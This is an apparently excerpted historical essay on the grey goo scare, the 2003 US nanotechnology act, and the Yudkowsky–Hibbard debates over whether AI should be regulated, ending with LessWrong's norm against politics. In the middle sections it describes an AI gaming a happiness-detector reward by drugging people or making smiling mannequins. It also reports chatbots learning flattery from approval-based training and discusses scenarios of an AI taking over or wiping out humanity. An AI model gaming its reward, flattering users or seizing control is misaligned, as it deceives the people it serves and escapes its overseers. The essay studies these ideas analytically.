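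Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which she and Drexler had founded, also testified for Drexler's side. She asked for a review of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for building large products with atomic precision, was feasible, with supporters and critics presenting their cases to unbiased physicists. She rejected bans on the familiar ground that law-abiding countries would lose the lead to others, and added that delay might itself be dangerous. She argued that a project begun in 2003 would have to be large and therefore easy to monitor, but that better tools would later let people do the same work faster and in places that were harder to monitor. She suggested that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project monitored by all interested parties, which could succeed in 10 to 15 years. She wrote that failing to develop the technology before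 hostile countries did would be "militarily disastrous".

People who feared strategic attraction expected public warnings to lead to this sort of advice, but in this case no crash programme followed. Peterson gave the likely reason in her testimony, saying that disagreement about feasibility was blocking both a large project and any effective study of its consequences. Legislators who doubted that the machines were possible had little reason to race to build them.

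### The study that Congress dropped

Peterson nearly got her review. The House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), describes an amendment by Representative David Wu. It required the National Academy of Sciences to study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, to recommend a research agenda for achieving it. The House passed the bill 405 to 19 in May, according to NIH's *H.R. 766 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

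The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), is dated 3 December, two days after the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared. Its feasibility study covers only "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew was possible. In this process, molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as they do in a growing crystal.

Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that had backed the bill, told *US News* that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". In the same remarks, which appear in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he doubted that the study would look at molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study". This suggests lobbying, but Modzelewski did not say who had changed the wording, and the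 reason he gave was that the ideas were scientifically disreputable, not that they might alarm the public.

Other parts of the act are hard to reconcile with an effort to suppress discussion of grey goo. Congress kept a second study, proposed by Representative Brad Sherman, on whether nanotechnology needed safety standards. It explicitly covers self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. Congress also wanted the programme to consider AI "which exceeds human capacity". It ordered experts to consider safety rules for self-replicating machines but did not ask them to find out whether anyone could build them. If legislators had mainly wanted to avoid frightening the public, they would more likely have dropped the safety study.

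Nor did the scare cost the field its money. The act authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years.

### Drexler plays down grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that a factory made of machines that could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. They still thought molecular manufacturing was dangerous because people might deliberately use it to make powerful weapons.

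Reporters found this hard to convey. Drexler complained that one Australian newspaper described him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, warning of something far more serious than grey goo.

The technical change predated the scare, although the paper looks like a retreat under pressure and the scare probably influenced its timing. Drexler had described desktop-scale factories in a 1992 book, and he wrote in 2004 that researchers had begun to abandon small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. He also insisted that no physical law forbids runaway replication.

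When people asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would have chosen a duller name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and switched sooner to describing a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet. He regretted how he had presented the danger, but said it would still have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks.

### Alarm or doubtful chemistry

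The best evidence that alarm turned the field against Drexler comes from Smalley. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had fascinated him and started his own work in nanotechnology. Yet he did not attack Drexler in *Scientific American* until ten years later, after Joy's essay, and he openly linked the grey goo nightmare to the fate of the federal programme. Drexler, who was hardly neutral, also thought that efforts to separate current research from grey goo had produced "false scientific denials". The timing is ambiguous, because the large federal budget arrived in the same year as the scare. Smalley might have wanted to distance the programme from Drexler's promises, which it could not keep, as much as from his warnings.

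Smalley's motives don't make his chemistry wrong. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* records that many scientists thought Drexler's tiny robots too absurd to consider, and they didn't need a public panic to reach that view. The New Atlantis (2004) took Drexler's side, arguing that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him in the dozen years since he had set out his ideas rigorously. But a design can also go unrefuted for years because few experts bother to examine it, so the lack of a sustained case against Drexler is weaker support than it seems.

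The National Research Council, the academy's research arm, considered molecular manufacturing in its 2006 review, despite the narrower wording of the act. The council called for experiments toward molecular manufacturing, according to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. This verdict was milder than Smalley's, although the machines had still not been demonstrated.

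Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, argues for a third explanation, that Drexler's circle alienated chemists by courting a popular audience before it had done much technical work and by speaking dismissively of mainstream science. Chemists resented seeing speculation get more attention than their own results, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting substantial funding. They then worked to keep its advocates out. On this account, chemists would have had most of the same grievances even if Drexler had written only about nanotechnology's benefits. Muehlhauser is very uncertain how much any of this mattered, and allows that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the field's slow growth.

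Doubtful chemistry was probably the main reason Drexler was discredited, since without it Smalley could not have dismissed him so easily. The scare gave Smalley and others a stronger reason to dismiss him in public. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for discredit than it first looks. Nanotechnology's leaders rejected one speculative danger and the people they associated with it, while some of them, like Colvin, asked for more research on the dangers of particles already on sale.

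### A lesson for AI, in hindsight

People who worried about AI could easily have noticed all this. Kurzweil testified at the House hearing and later joined the Singularity Institute's board, and Drexler later worked at FHI. The hearing also came up in a mailing-list quarrel involving the Institute. Treder (2004), in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, announced the Phoenix and Drexler paper on extropy-chat, a transhumanist mailing list. But none of these connections is evidence that anyone decided to keep quiet about AI because of what had happened to Drexler.

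Muehlhauser is the source for the link between the two fields, and he made it only in 2017. He had led the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, from 2011 to 2015, and was now researching the growth of young fields for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded AI safety. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the new field of AI risk research, and he drew on conversations with some of the earliest advocates of molecular nanotechnology. He may have held the same view while he ran the Institute, but that is a guess. It is a later inference that the nanotechnology precedent explains why the Institute did not campaign in the 2000s. Even in 2017, he was concerned that advocates had sought publicity before doing the technical work, which supports doing research first but not staying silent afterwards.

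## The Singularity Institute's case against campaigning, and its first critic

The Singularity Institute had its own reasons, apart from Drexler's example, to distrust a public campaign. In 2001, two years before the House hearing on nanotechnology, it published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length technical document in which Yudkowsky explained how a self-improving AI might acquire and keep good goals. In the closing chapter, on policy, he argued against both regulation and relinquishment. He claimed that a halt could not work and, separately, that asking for one would do harm.

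### Why delay looked dangerous

Yudkowsky thought that people reason badly about risks to all of humanity because they find every such risk unacceptable and so refuse to compare them. Suppose they can accept a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, or gamble on a plan that supposedly has a 5 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 95 per cent chance of raising it to 90 per cent. The gamble carries an 85.5 per cent risk overall, but frightened people may still prefer it because it seems to offer a way out. Yudkowsky regarded a halt to AI as roughly this kind of gamble.

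He thought delay was dangerous because computers kept getting faster. The more computing power programmers have, the less they need to understand to build an AI, because they can rely partly on brute force. But making an AI friendly requires understanding, which faster chips don't provide. Anyone who could build an AI on an ordinary PC in 2001 would have to be a genius, and would hopefully know a lot about Friendly AI too. With vastly more powerful machines, a merely competent programmer might build an AI without being able to make it safe, and with enough computing power, somebody might even create one by accident. So a campaign that slowed AI research but not chipmaking would make the eventual AI more dangerous.

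Yudkowsky also wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. He argued that a Friendly AI could help people control nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe.

The rest of his case depends heavily on these two assumptions, because they lead him to count any slowing of AI as harmful. Someone who thinks researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer will consider much of the damage he lists a benefit.

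### Panic and the "same brush"

Yudkowsky thought public approval would speed AI up, which he wanted, and might bring donations to nonprofit projects. He objected to public disapproval, which he expected would most likely come from "a technophobic panic reaction". People in a panic would not distinguish between careful and careless projects, so Friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush" as everything else. The Institute would then find it harder to spread its ideas among academics and companies.

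He also thought campaigners would mislead the public about the danger by encouraging an "us vs. them" attitude, in which an AI resents its makers as a human captive would. People who imagine AI this way ask for stronger restraints. Yudkowsky thought designers had to build an AI that wanted to remain friendly, because restraints would be nearly useless if an AI much cleverer than its makers stopped wanting to.

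He allowed that a group that understood all this, and was careful to emphasize only realistic dangers, would do much less damage, but he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would ever exist. His prediction of harm therefore depends on a guess about who would campaign and how competent they would be. He supported that guess with a general remark that technophobia had outweighed hard numbers in much clearer engineering disputes, but gave no examples.

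### Congress, the courts and the people who ignore a ban

A panic would also make bad laws more likely. Yudkowsky had heard many proposals to make some part of an AI's design compulsory, and all of them called for an "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, like the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought such absolute rules appeal to people psychologically whether or not they work. Legislators who wanted to control a rebellious machine would also see loopholes in features he considered essential, such as an AI's ability to modify itself. If anyone tried to get Congress to regulate AI, he expected the rules to be "completely unworkable".

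He preferred to rely on talent, arguing that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem of Friendly AI. A review board could help if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the other projects. He doubted that a committee of elderly scientists who could not build an AI would know how to make one safe.

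Even a correct theory of Friendly AI would be hard to enforce. The Foresight Institute had proposed that any self-replicating device should carry its blueprint in encrypted form, so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check that fairly easily, but could hardly check whether programmers had deceived themselves about their own motives while teaching an AI right from wrong. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who didn't grasp the idea would comply by writing code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court objectively verify compliance. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject.

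He first questioned whether relinquishment was feasible. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and he replied that if humanity were united enough to do that, it could more easily end world hunger. He argued that the United States and most other countries might adopt a ban, but computers would keep improving until AI came within reach of a country that ignored the ban, then of a faction, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, as a test case, before he would believe it could turn away from computing.

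Then he asked what would happen if a group campaigned for relinquishment anyway. If the group persuaded many people without changing the law, he expected the idea that AI is evil to spread and obstruct the Institute's work. If it won enough power to start banning AI, academics would stop discussing Friendly AI, projects would disappear from public view, and the lead would pass to countries or factions that ignored the law and probably cared less about safety. He thought the lead might shift this way even without a law. If respectable people came to regard all AI research as "irresponsible", the most advanced project would be much more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state.

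Yudkowsky's alternative was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you want first and speeding it up. The Institute did this by starting its own Friendly AI project and urging other projects to adopt its ideas. It could do some good this way without first winning political power.

This argument rests mainly on displacement and unworkable rules. Strategic attraction is almost absent. Yudkowsky mentions a rogue state as somewhere the lead might go after a ban, but he doesn't worry that a government will read the warnings and decide that it wants AGI. This is less surprising given that in 2001 he wanted AI to come soon and was trying to interest more people in building it, provided that they built it his way.

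### A critic in Wisconsin

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had written a book about superintelligent machines and shared the Institute's belief that they could be dangerous. On 9 May 2003 he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to two mailing lists, one about AGI and one called SL4, where the Institute's supporters gathered. In it he quoted Yudkowsky's prediction of unworkable rules and called the neglect of politics "a fundamental error" (Hibbard 2003).

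Hibbard argued that corporations and governments would build the largest AIs and choose their values. Corporations would build them for profit, and governments would build them for political and military power. The good intentions of individual researchers would not prevent this, because wealthy organizations would hire the researchers, buy their ideas or read them in journals. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers that cost $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. He thought the dangerous ones would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

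He argued that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force these organizations to protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development, and compared its rules to those for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He knew from the SL4 discussion of that spring's nanotechnology hearing that researchers might resist. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could define them to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines.

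Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem is that someone might do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI any chosen set of values can just as well give it values that are fair to the whole species, which leaves people "nothing to fight over". Without that knowledge, he said, the AI will not do what its builders meant, so fighting for the right to choose its values is fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He admitted that his theory was incomplete, and said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them alone.

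This is a serious answer to the claim that selfish owners are the main danger. However, it only briefly covers the intermediate case of an AI that obeys its owner well enough to make the owner very powerful but isn't clever enough to destroy anyone by accident.

### Six disagreements

Yudkowsky suggested that Hibbard's politics came from "an extremely different model of AI" and listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making. Hibbard answered them one by one on 11 May.

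| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer | Does the dispute depend on a hard takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term", and intelligence includes foresight | No |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but nobody can keep the important ones from powerful organizations | Largely, since a sudden insight might put one project far ahead |
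| AI improves gradually everywhere, so no "first" AI matters | He asked where Yudkowsky had got this idea | Yes |
| Anyone can easily give an AI any morality | He never said that safe AI was easy | No |
| Government staff can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People expect them to do this for nuclear plants | No |
| Officials can understand the choices at stake, and public control is worth the loss of expertise | AIs built for profit or military victory could harm everyone else | Partly, since slower AI leaves more time for such conflicts |

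Two weeks later the AGI developer Ben Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. Hibbard, who quoted the suggestion on 26 May, mostly agreed. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and he expected it to take years or decades more before their intelligence rose very quickly, because they would need long experience to use it well. He thought science fiction had prepared people for the danger, so they would be frightened when machines began to surprise them, and politicians would react. Yudkowsky had already written that he worried only about AIs that "go FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. He said he might dismiss the dispute as "ordinary politics" if powerful organizations owned programs that could not improve themselves rapidly.

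Whether politics matters depends largely on how fast takeoff happens. If it lasts a week, a legislature has no time to act, and the intentions of one small team may decide the outcome. If it takes 20 years, a movement and an agency could matter a great deal. But the speed of takeoff doesn't determine whether anybody can write down good values for a machine or recognize them in someone else's design. A slow takeoff would help engineers and inspectors by letting them learn from failures, but they could still fail at both tasks. People would also still disagree about whether Congress is competent.

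A "hard" takeoff also doesn't have to be instantaneous. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later blog post, Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his argument. Congress could pass an emergency law in that time, though it would be very little time for a treaty.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed more on immediate policy than their tone suggests. Hibbard also rejected Joy's proposal, because he thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely. He wrote that regulation would be "counter-productive" in 2003, when nobody was near real machine intelligence. But he wanted people to accept the need for a movement and for eventual rules, whereas Yudkowsky thought such a movement would itself be a danger.

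### Name one regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve humanity's chances if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met the challenge. Hibbard answered three days later, warning that he had no experience of law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his ideas.

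Hibbard's draft rule covered any machine that could learn and performed at least *N* mathematical operations a second. He guessed that *N* should be about 10<sup>15</sup>, low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. The rule would not cover most weather models, because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could be exempted on application. A machine under the rule had to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the thing its learning would reward. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language.

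Most of the message is about enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. In a looser version, the government would also license outside projects, put inspectors in their design teams, and require the designers to prove that their systems complied. Hibbard noted that chips are widespread but made in relatively few factories, so manufacturers could build a control into every powerful chip that would shut it down if someone used it in a large, uncertified cluster. The police could recruit informers, because an ambitious project needs many people and some of them will quarrel. Treaties would ban military use above the limit and create inspectorates like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

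He also listed ways the plan could fail. A cheap new kind of computer might make the limit meaningless, Goertzel's project might reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some geniuses.

Hibbard also answered the displacement argument. He argued that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down, while large companies and government agencies would cooperate and contribute their resources. He imagined a federal safe AI project with a budget comparable to the whole US defence budget, then about $400 billion. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", but hoped that democracies would develop advanced AI first and that dictatorships were gradually disappearing.

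Hibbard's remedy for dangerous AI was a crash programme to build AI, which would have alarmed people who feared strategic attraction. He did not ask how other governments would react to such a programme, though he did foresee that frightened governments might respond to a growing AI with "a sort of national security war".

Yudkowsky, as Hibbard quotes him, objected that an AI could satisfy the rule's central value by drugging people, or by filling space with quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy faces, and that it would seem to work properly until it was powerful enough to replace the humans. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would form a rich picture of long-term happiness and connect it with things like family, freedom and useful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll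 and a tape recorder.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here. Hibbard's example shows that a human who likes a happy voice also cares about the person, but his rule would have rewarded the machine only for what the detector recognized. More intelligence would make the machine better at getting that reward, but the rule would not make it care about what the detector was meant to measure. The exchange is also a small piece of evidence for Yudkowsky's premise about unworkable rules, because a well-informed scientist who wanted to protect humanity had proposed a legal requirement that might have made things worse.

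But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to the enforcement part of the proposal. Licences, inspections and controls on chips could enforce other rules, including one that nobody may build such a machine yet.

### Whom to trust

The argument became personal when it turned to voters. On 21 May Samantha Atkins, another SL4 member, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so the masses did not deserve Hibbard's faith. Hibbard quotes Yudkowsky as saying that democracy has "known bugs" and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

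In a note added to his critique, Hibbard wrote that the Institute's contempt for the public reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He warned that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always lead to misery when they get power.

Neither man really answered the other. A badly designed reward would still be unsafe if voters approved it, but a small group of researchers can also fail to notice how little it knows, and nobody can vote it out. Yudkowsky had said in the same exchange that his own theory was unfinished.

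Three years later, Hibbard raised the issue again in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), apparently submitted for the first Singularity Summit at Stanford. He asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and let it "take over the world" before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce a friendly design without government?

He had some grounds for the suspicion. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had described a "Sysop Scenario", in which a Friendly superintelligence would run the solar system's matter much as an administrator runs a computer network. It would stay out of people's lives but stop them from harming one another. If that were possible, the Institute would not need a law to make other projects safe, because its own AI would make them safe.

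### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky soon published a more careful account of why one small project might be enough. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) was a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft two years earlier, and in a message quoted in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. In the acknowledgements to a later draft, Yudkowsky (2006) thanked Hibbard for comments. The chapter used Hibbard's work as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of program.

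Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, so a single defector can ruin it. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most of some existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the member states of the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs only money, talent and will concentrated on one task. He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, though people kept proposing them. In his view, majoritarian strategies sometimes work but take decades, and history books mislead readers by focusing on the few movements that succeeded. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

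Which type of strategy can work for AI depends on how powerful a single AI can become. Yudkowsky thought people could no more choose that than they could choose the speed of light. He set out four cases.

A majoritarian strategy makes sense if the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe on its own and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Researchers could then learn from each other's successes. A law could require them to publish their safety strategies, or punish those whose AIs did damage, and it could work without preventing every mistake. This is a notable change from 2001, when he had marked regulation with a minus sign.

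An easy local strategy also assumes that the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and that even one friendly AI, working with human institutions, could hold off any number of unfriendly ones. People would then need to build only one good AI and recognize it as good.

The difficult local strategy applies if there is a "first-mover effect", where the first AI to cross some threshold decides the outcome. An unfriendly AI in that position can wipe humanity out, while a friendly one can prevent hostile AIs from appearing or doing harm. Researchers would have to succeed only once, but on the first serious attempt and before anybody less careful finished.

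A unanimous strategy, which works only if everyone cooperates, becomes necessary if one AI can destroy humanity despite the protection of friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more. Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed in that case, because someone would eventually build an AI that destroyed it.

He bet on the first-mover effect because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence. He expected them partly because an AI could improve itself. Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,700, before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the process never has to stop. A tiny difference in design could therefore separate an AI that stalls from one that becomes vastly more intelligent. The calculation assumes that *k* stays the same, but improvements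 might well get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

He added that if no sharp jump came, people should be able to switch to making sure most AIs were friendly. The technical work for the harder case would still be useful.

Yudkowsky uses the classification mainly to argue that campaigns are infeasible. He explains why movements usually fail and why bans need impossible cooperation, but in describing the three types he does not repeat his earlier claim that campaigners do harm. He comes closest to arguing that campaigns backfire when he warns about sudden funding. If the Gates Foundation suddenly offered $100 million for Friendly AI, he writes, thousands of scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit, and the field would fill with wrong answers. He prefers multi-year grants to promising young researchers who are already interested. His warning implies that even a successful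 and popular campaign might hurt the field if it came too early.

### The premises after 25 years

Hibbard was right about who would build powerful AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable models available to the public, spend billions of dollars a year on computing. A single large AI data centre can cost more than the $5 billion computer he imagined. These companies write documents that set out how their models should behave, and hundreds of millions of people talk to those models. Talented researchers also matter, but most of them work for organisations with large computing resources, and the Singularity Institute never built an AI of its own.

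Yudkowsky saw more clearly than Hibbard that companies can choose the values they want and still fail to instil them. Developers train modern models with enormous amounts of computing power without understanding in detail what they produce, which is close to the brute-force approach he feared. A mild form of the failure he predicted for Hibbard's happiness detector has also occurred. When developers reward chatbots for answers that people like, the chatbots tend to learn flattery, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT for that reason. These failures also give less reason to share his trust in the selection of talent, because people who were brilliant at building AI have not become equally good at making it safe.

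Yudkowsky's specific prediction about Congress has held up poorly. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier AI contains anything like an unbreakable Asimov law. They mostly require the largest developers to assess risks, document what they do and report serious incidents. Critics can still argue that such rules are burdensome or too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Hibbard, however, was too optimistic about how quickly regulation would come. He thought frightened voters would reject unregulated AI just as they would reject unregulated nuclear power, but four years after ChatGPT appeared, Congress had not created a licensing system for AI like the one for nuclear plants.

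Hibbard's idea of a computing threshold is still in use, but his number is out of date. The European act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. A machine running at Hibbard's limit of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need over 300 years to do that many. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is about as fast as his limit at the low precision that AI training uses, and a PlayStation 5 is faster than the chips he wanted to keep out of open sale. Any fixed limit of this kind would have needed repeated revision to avoid covering a great deal of harmless software. Yudkowsky expected roughly this problem from regulation, though a regulator can fix it by raising the limit.

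The argument about courts is half right, because no inspector can examine a large neural network and certify that its goals are good. But Yudkowsky asked for a law that a court could verify and that would guarantee success, and no safety law meets that standard. Aviation law, for example, doesn't guarantee that planes won't crash. A court can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, hid an accident or used more computing power than its licence allowed, and rules about those things may reduce the risk.

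His fear that Friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush" has not come true so far, at least among researchers. Technical AI safety had grown to hundreds of researchers by 2025, after two years of loud public warnings. The warnings clearly did not prevent this growth, though they may not have caused it, since companies with powerful products had their own reasons to hire safety researchers.

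Some of the best-known warnings since 2023 have come from leading AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so technophobes were not the main source of the alarm either. Yudkowsky, who in 2001 thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that a group opposed to AI would understand the subject as he did, now helps lead such a group and campaigns for an international halt. Lawfare describes his latest book, written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as an attempt to explain his outlook to a broad audience.

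His change of mind seems at odds with the 2008 classification, since he had written that halting a technology usually needs an impossible unanimity. He changed his mind partly because he came to expect that researchers would fail to make AI safe in time, which rules out the local strategy. The cost of building advanced AI has also reduced the number of people who would have to agree to a halt. In 2001 he imagined AI coming within reach of a lone hacker. As long as the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of specialized chips from a handful of factories, halting work on them would need the agreement of a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies. That would be extremely difficult, but it is closer to a majoritarian strategy than a unanimous one.

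This also changes the displacement argument, which is still the strongest of his premises. If one country stopped, the lead would probably pass to well-funded companies in another rather than to a fringe group, and China has several such companies not far behind. Yudkowsky mostly assumed, rather than argued, that the new leaders would be less careful. His point about delay still has some force, because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of matching last year's best model. A halt that depended on the cost of computing would therefore have to become stricter every year.

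## LessWrong's norm against political argument

Yudkowsky's distrust of Congress concerned AI policy in particular, but his short 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* was about political argument in general. Its title became one of the best-known slogans on LessWrong. The essay contains no advice about AI policy, and most of the reasons people gave for the norm that grew out of it were unrelated to public alarm. Critics have since argued that the slogan left the community unprepared for politics, including the politics of AI.

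### The 2007 essay

Yudkowsky wrote about how to teach and practise reasoning. He thought people reason badly about politics because being on the wrong side of a dispute could get their distant ancestors killed. As a result, he thought, they treat arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, and conceding a point feels like treachery. He thought scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work could do this too.

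Yudkowsky took his example from AI. It is a standard puzzle in the study of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. The puzzle is whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Yudkowsky complained that it distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses.

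He advised writers to avoid current politics if they possibly could when making a point about science or rationality. If the point was about politics, he suggested using an old example, such as Louis XVI and the French Revolution. If they had to discuss a live dispute, such as attempts to ban evolution from schools, he said they could do so but shouldn't blame a whole party for it.

Yudkowsky set limits on this advice. He wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical", and called politics an important subject to which people should "individually apply" their rationality. But he thought it was a terrible subject in which to learn or discuss rationality, "unless all the discussants are already rational". Nobody is fully rational, so that exception is hard to use, and some later readers took it to mean that they should never discuss politics with anyone.

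Yudkowsky wrote about policy himself. LessWrong's index page *Politics* lists his *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* among the site's main posts on the subject. Around the time of that post, he discussed a proposal for shops that could sell banned products, and pointed out that a poor mother of five would buy a poisonous remedy there and die. He meant this as a factual statement about a harm the policy would cause, but some readers took it as an argument for regulation, which was the habit he had been complaining about.

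### How the advice became a taboo

When Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009, he temporarily banned discussion of AGI and the singularity, but not politics. The ban was to last until the end of April, according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*. He thought Overcoming Bias had recently spent too much time on the two banned topics and too little on rationality.

The taboo on politics developed informally. By early 2012, members who defended it and members who disliked it agreed that the essay had never called for a ban. One critic complained that a vocal group now treated even feminism, the purpose of juries and the merits of democracy as off limits. The slogan had also spread beyond the site. The thread *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com* reproduces part of a newspaper column by Gene Healy, who quoted Yudkowsky to support his claim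 that "politics makes us worse". Healy was attacking politics itself, which Yudkowsky had not done.

In *Politics is hard mode* (July 2014), LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger proposed replacing the slogan. He quoted Miri Mogilevsky, who had seen it used as a sneer in comment threads and thought more highly of the idea after reading the essay it came from. She pointed out that some people would call it "politics" if she described being a woman at mostly male gatherings. Bensinger added that people often regard the status quo as neutral and only objections to it as political, so a ban is hard to apply fairly. He preferred "hard mode", a term from video games, because it suggests that political discussion is difficult without implying that anyone who tries it is stupid.

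Yudkowsky replied that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been closer to what he meant. He also cited Robin Hanson's advice to "tug the rope sideways". Hanson compared politics to a tug of war in which one more person hardly matters, and argued that someone with little influence should push for changes that neither side opposes. In 2014 few policies fitted that description better than rules for AGI, on which neither American party had a position.

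A moderator of the site described the change similarly in January 2020, writing in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* that the essay had turned into "a norm a bit more expansive than the original post suggests". The notice warned members that the site might hide posts about that year's presidential election. In the comments, people who had used the site in 2016 disagreed about how strict it had been then. One remembered "basically just a ban", while another remembered members voluntarily following an unwritten norm.

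A year later Raemon, another moderator, reprinted nearly the whole essay under a new title, *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*. He explained that many people remembered only the slogan, because they had never read the original or had forgotten the details. Some of them took it to mean that politics was bad, and the site "ended up having a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". He did not know whether that had been good or bad for the site. A commenter suggested that the slogan also survived because telling newcomers that politics kills minds is more polite than telling them that they in particular aren't ready to discuss it.

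### Reasons for the norm

Yudkowsky gave the oldest reason for the norm, which is that political examples spoil people's reasoning. The 2020 notice repeats it. Its author explained that a discussion of how factions form will go better if the example factions disagree about vanilla ice cream, because readers given real factions will argue about which one is right.

Another reason was to keep a mixed membership together. The moderator worried that if members with a slight interest in politics began discussing it, they would draw in people with a stronger interest, and that this might get out of control. Meanwhile, people who had come for the site's main subject would leave because they were bored, feared for their reputations or were harassed.

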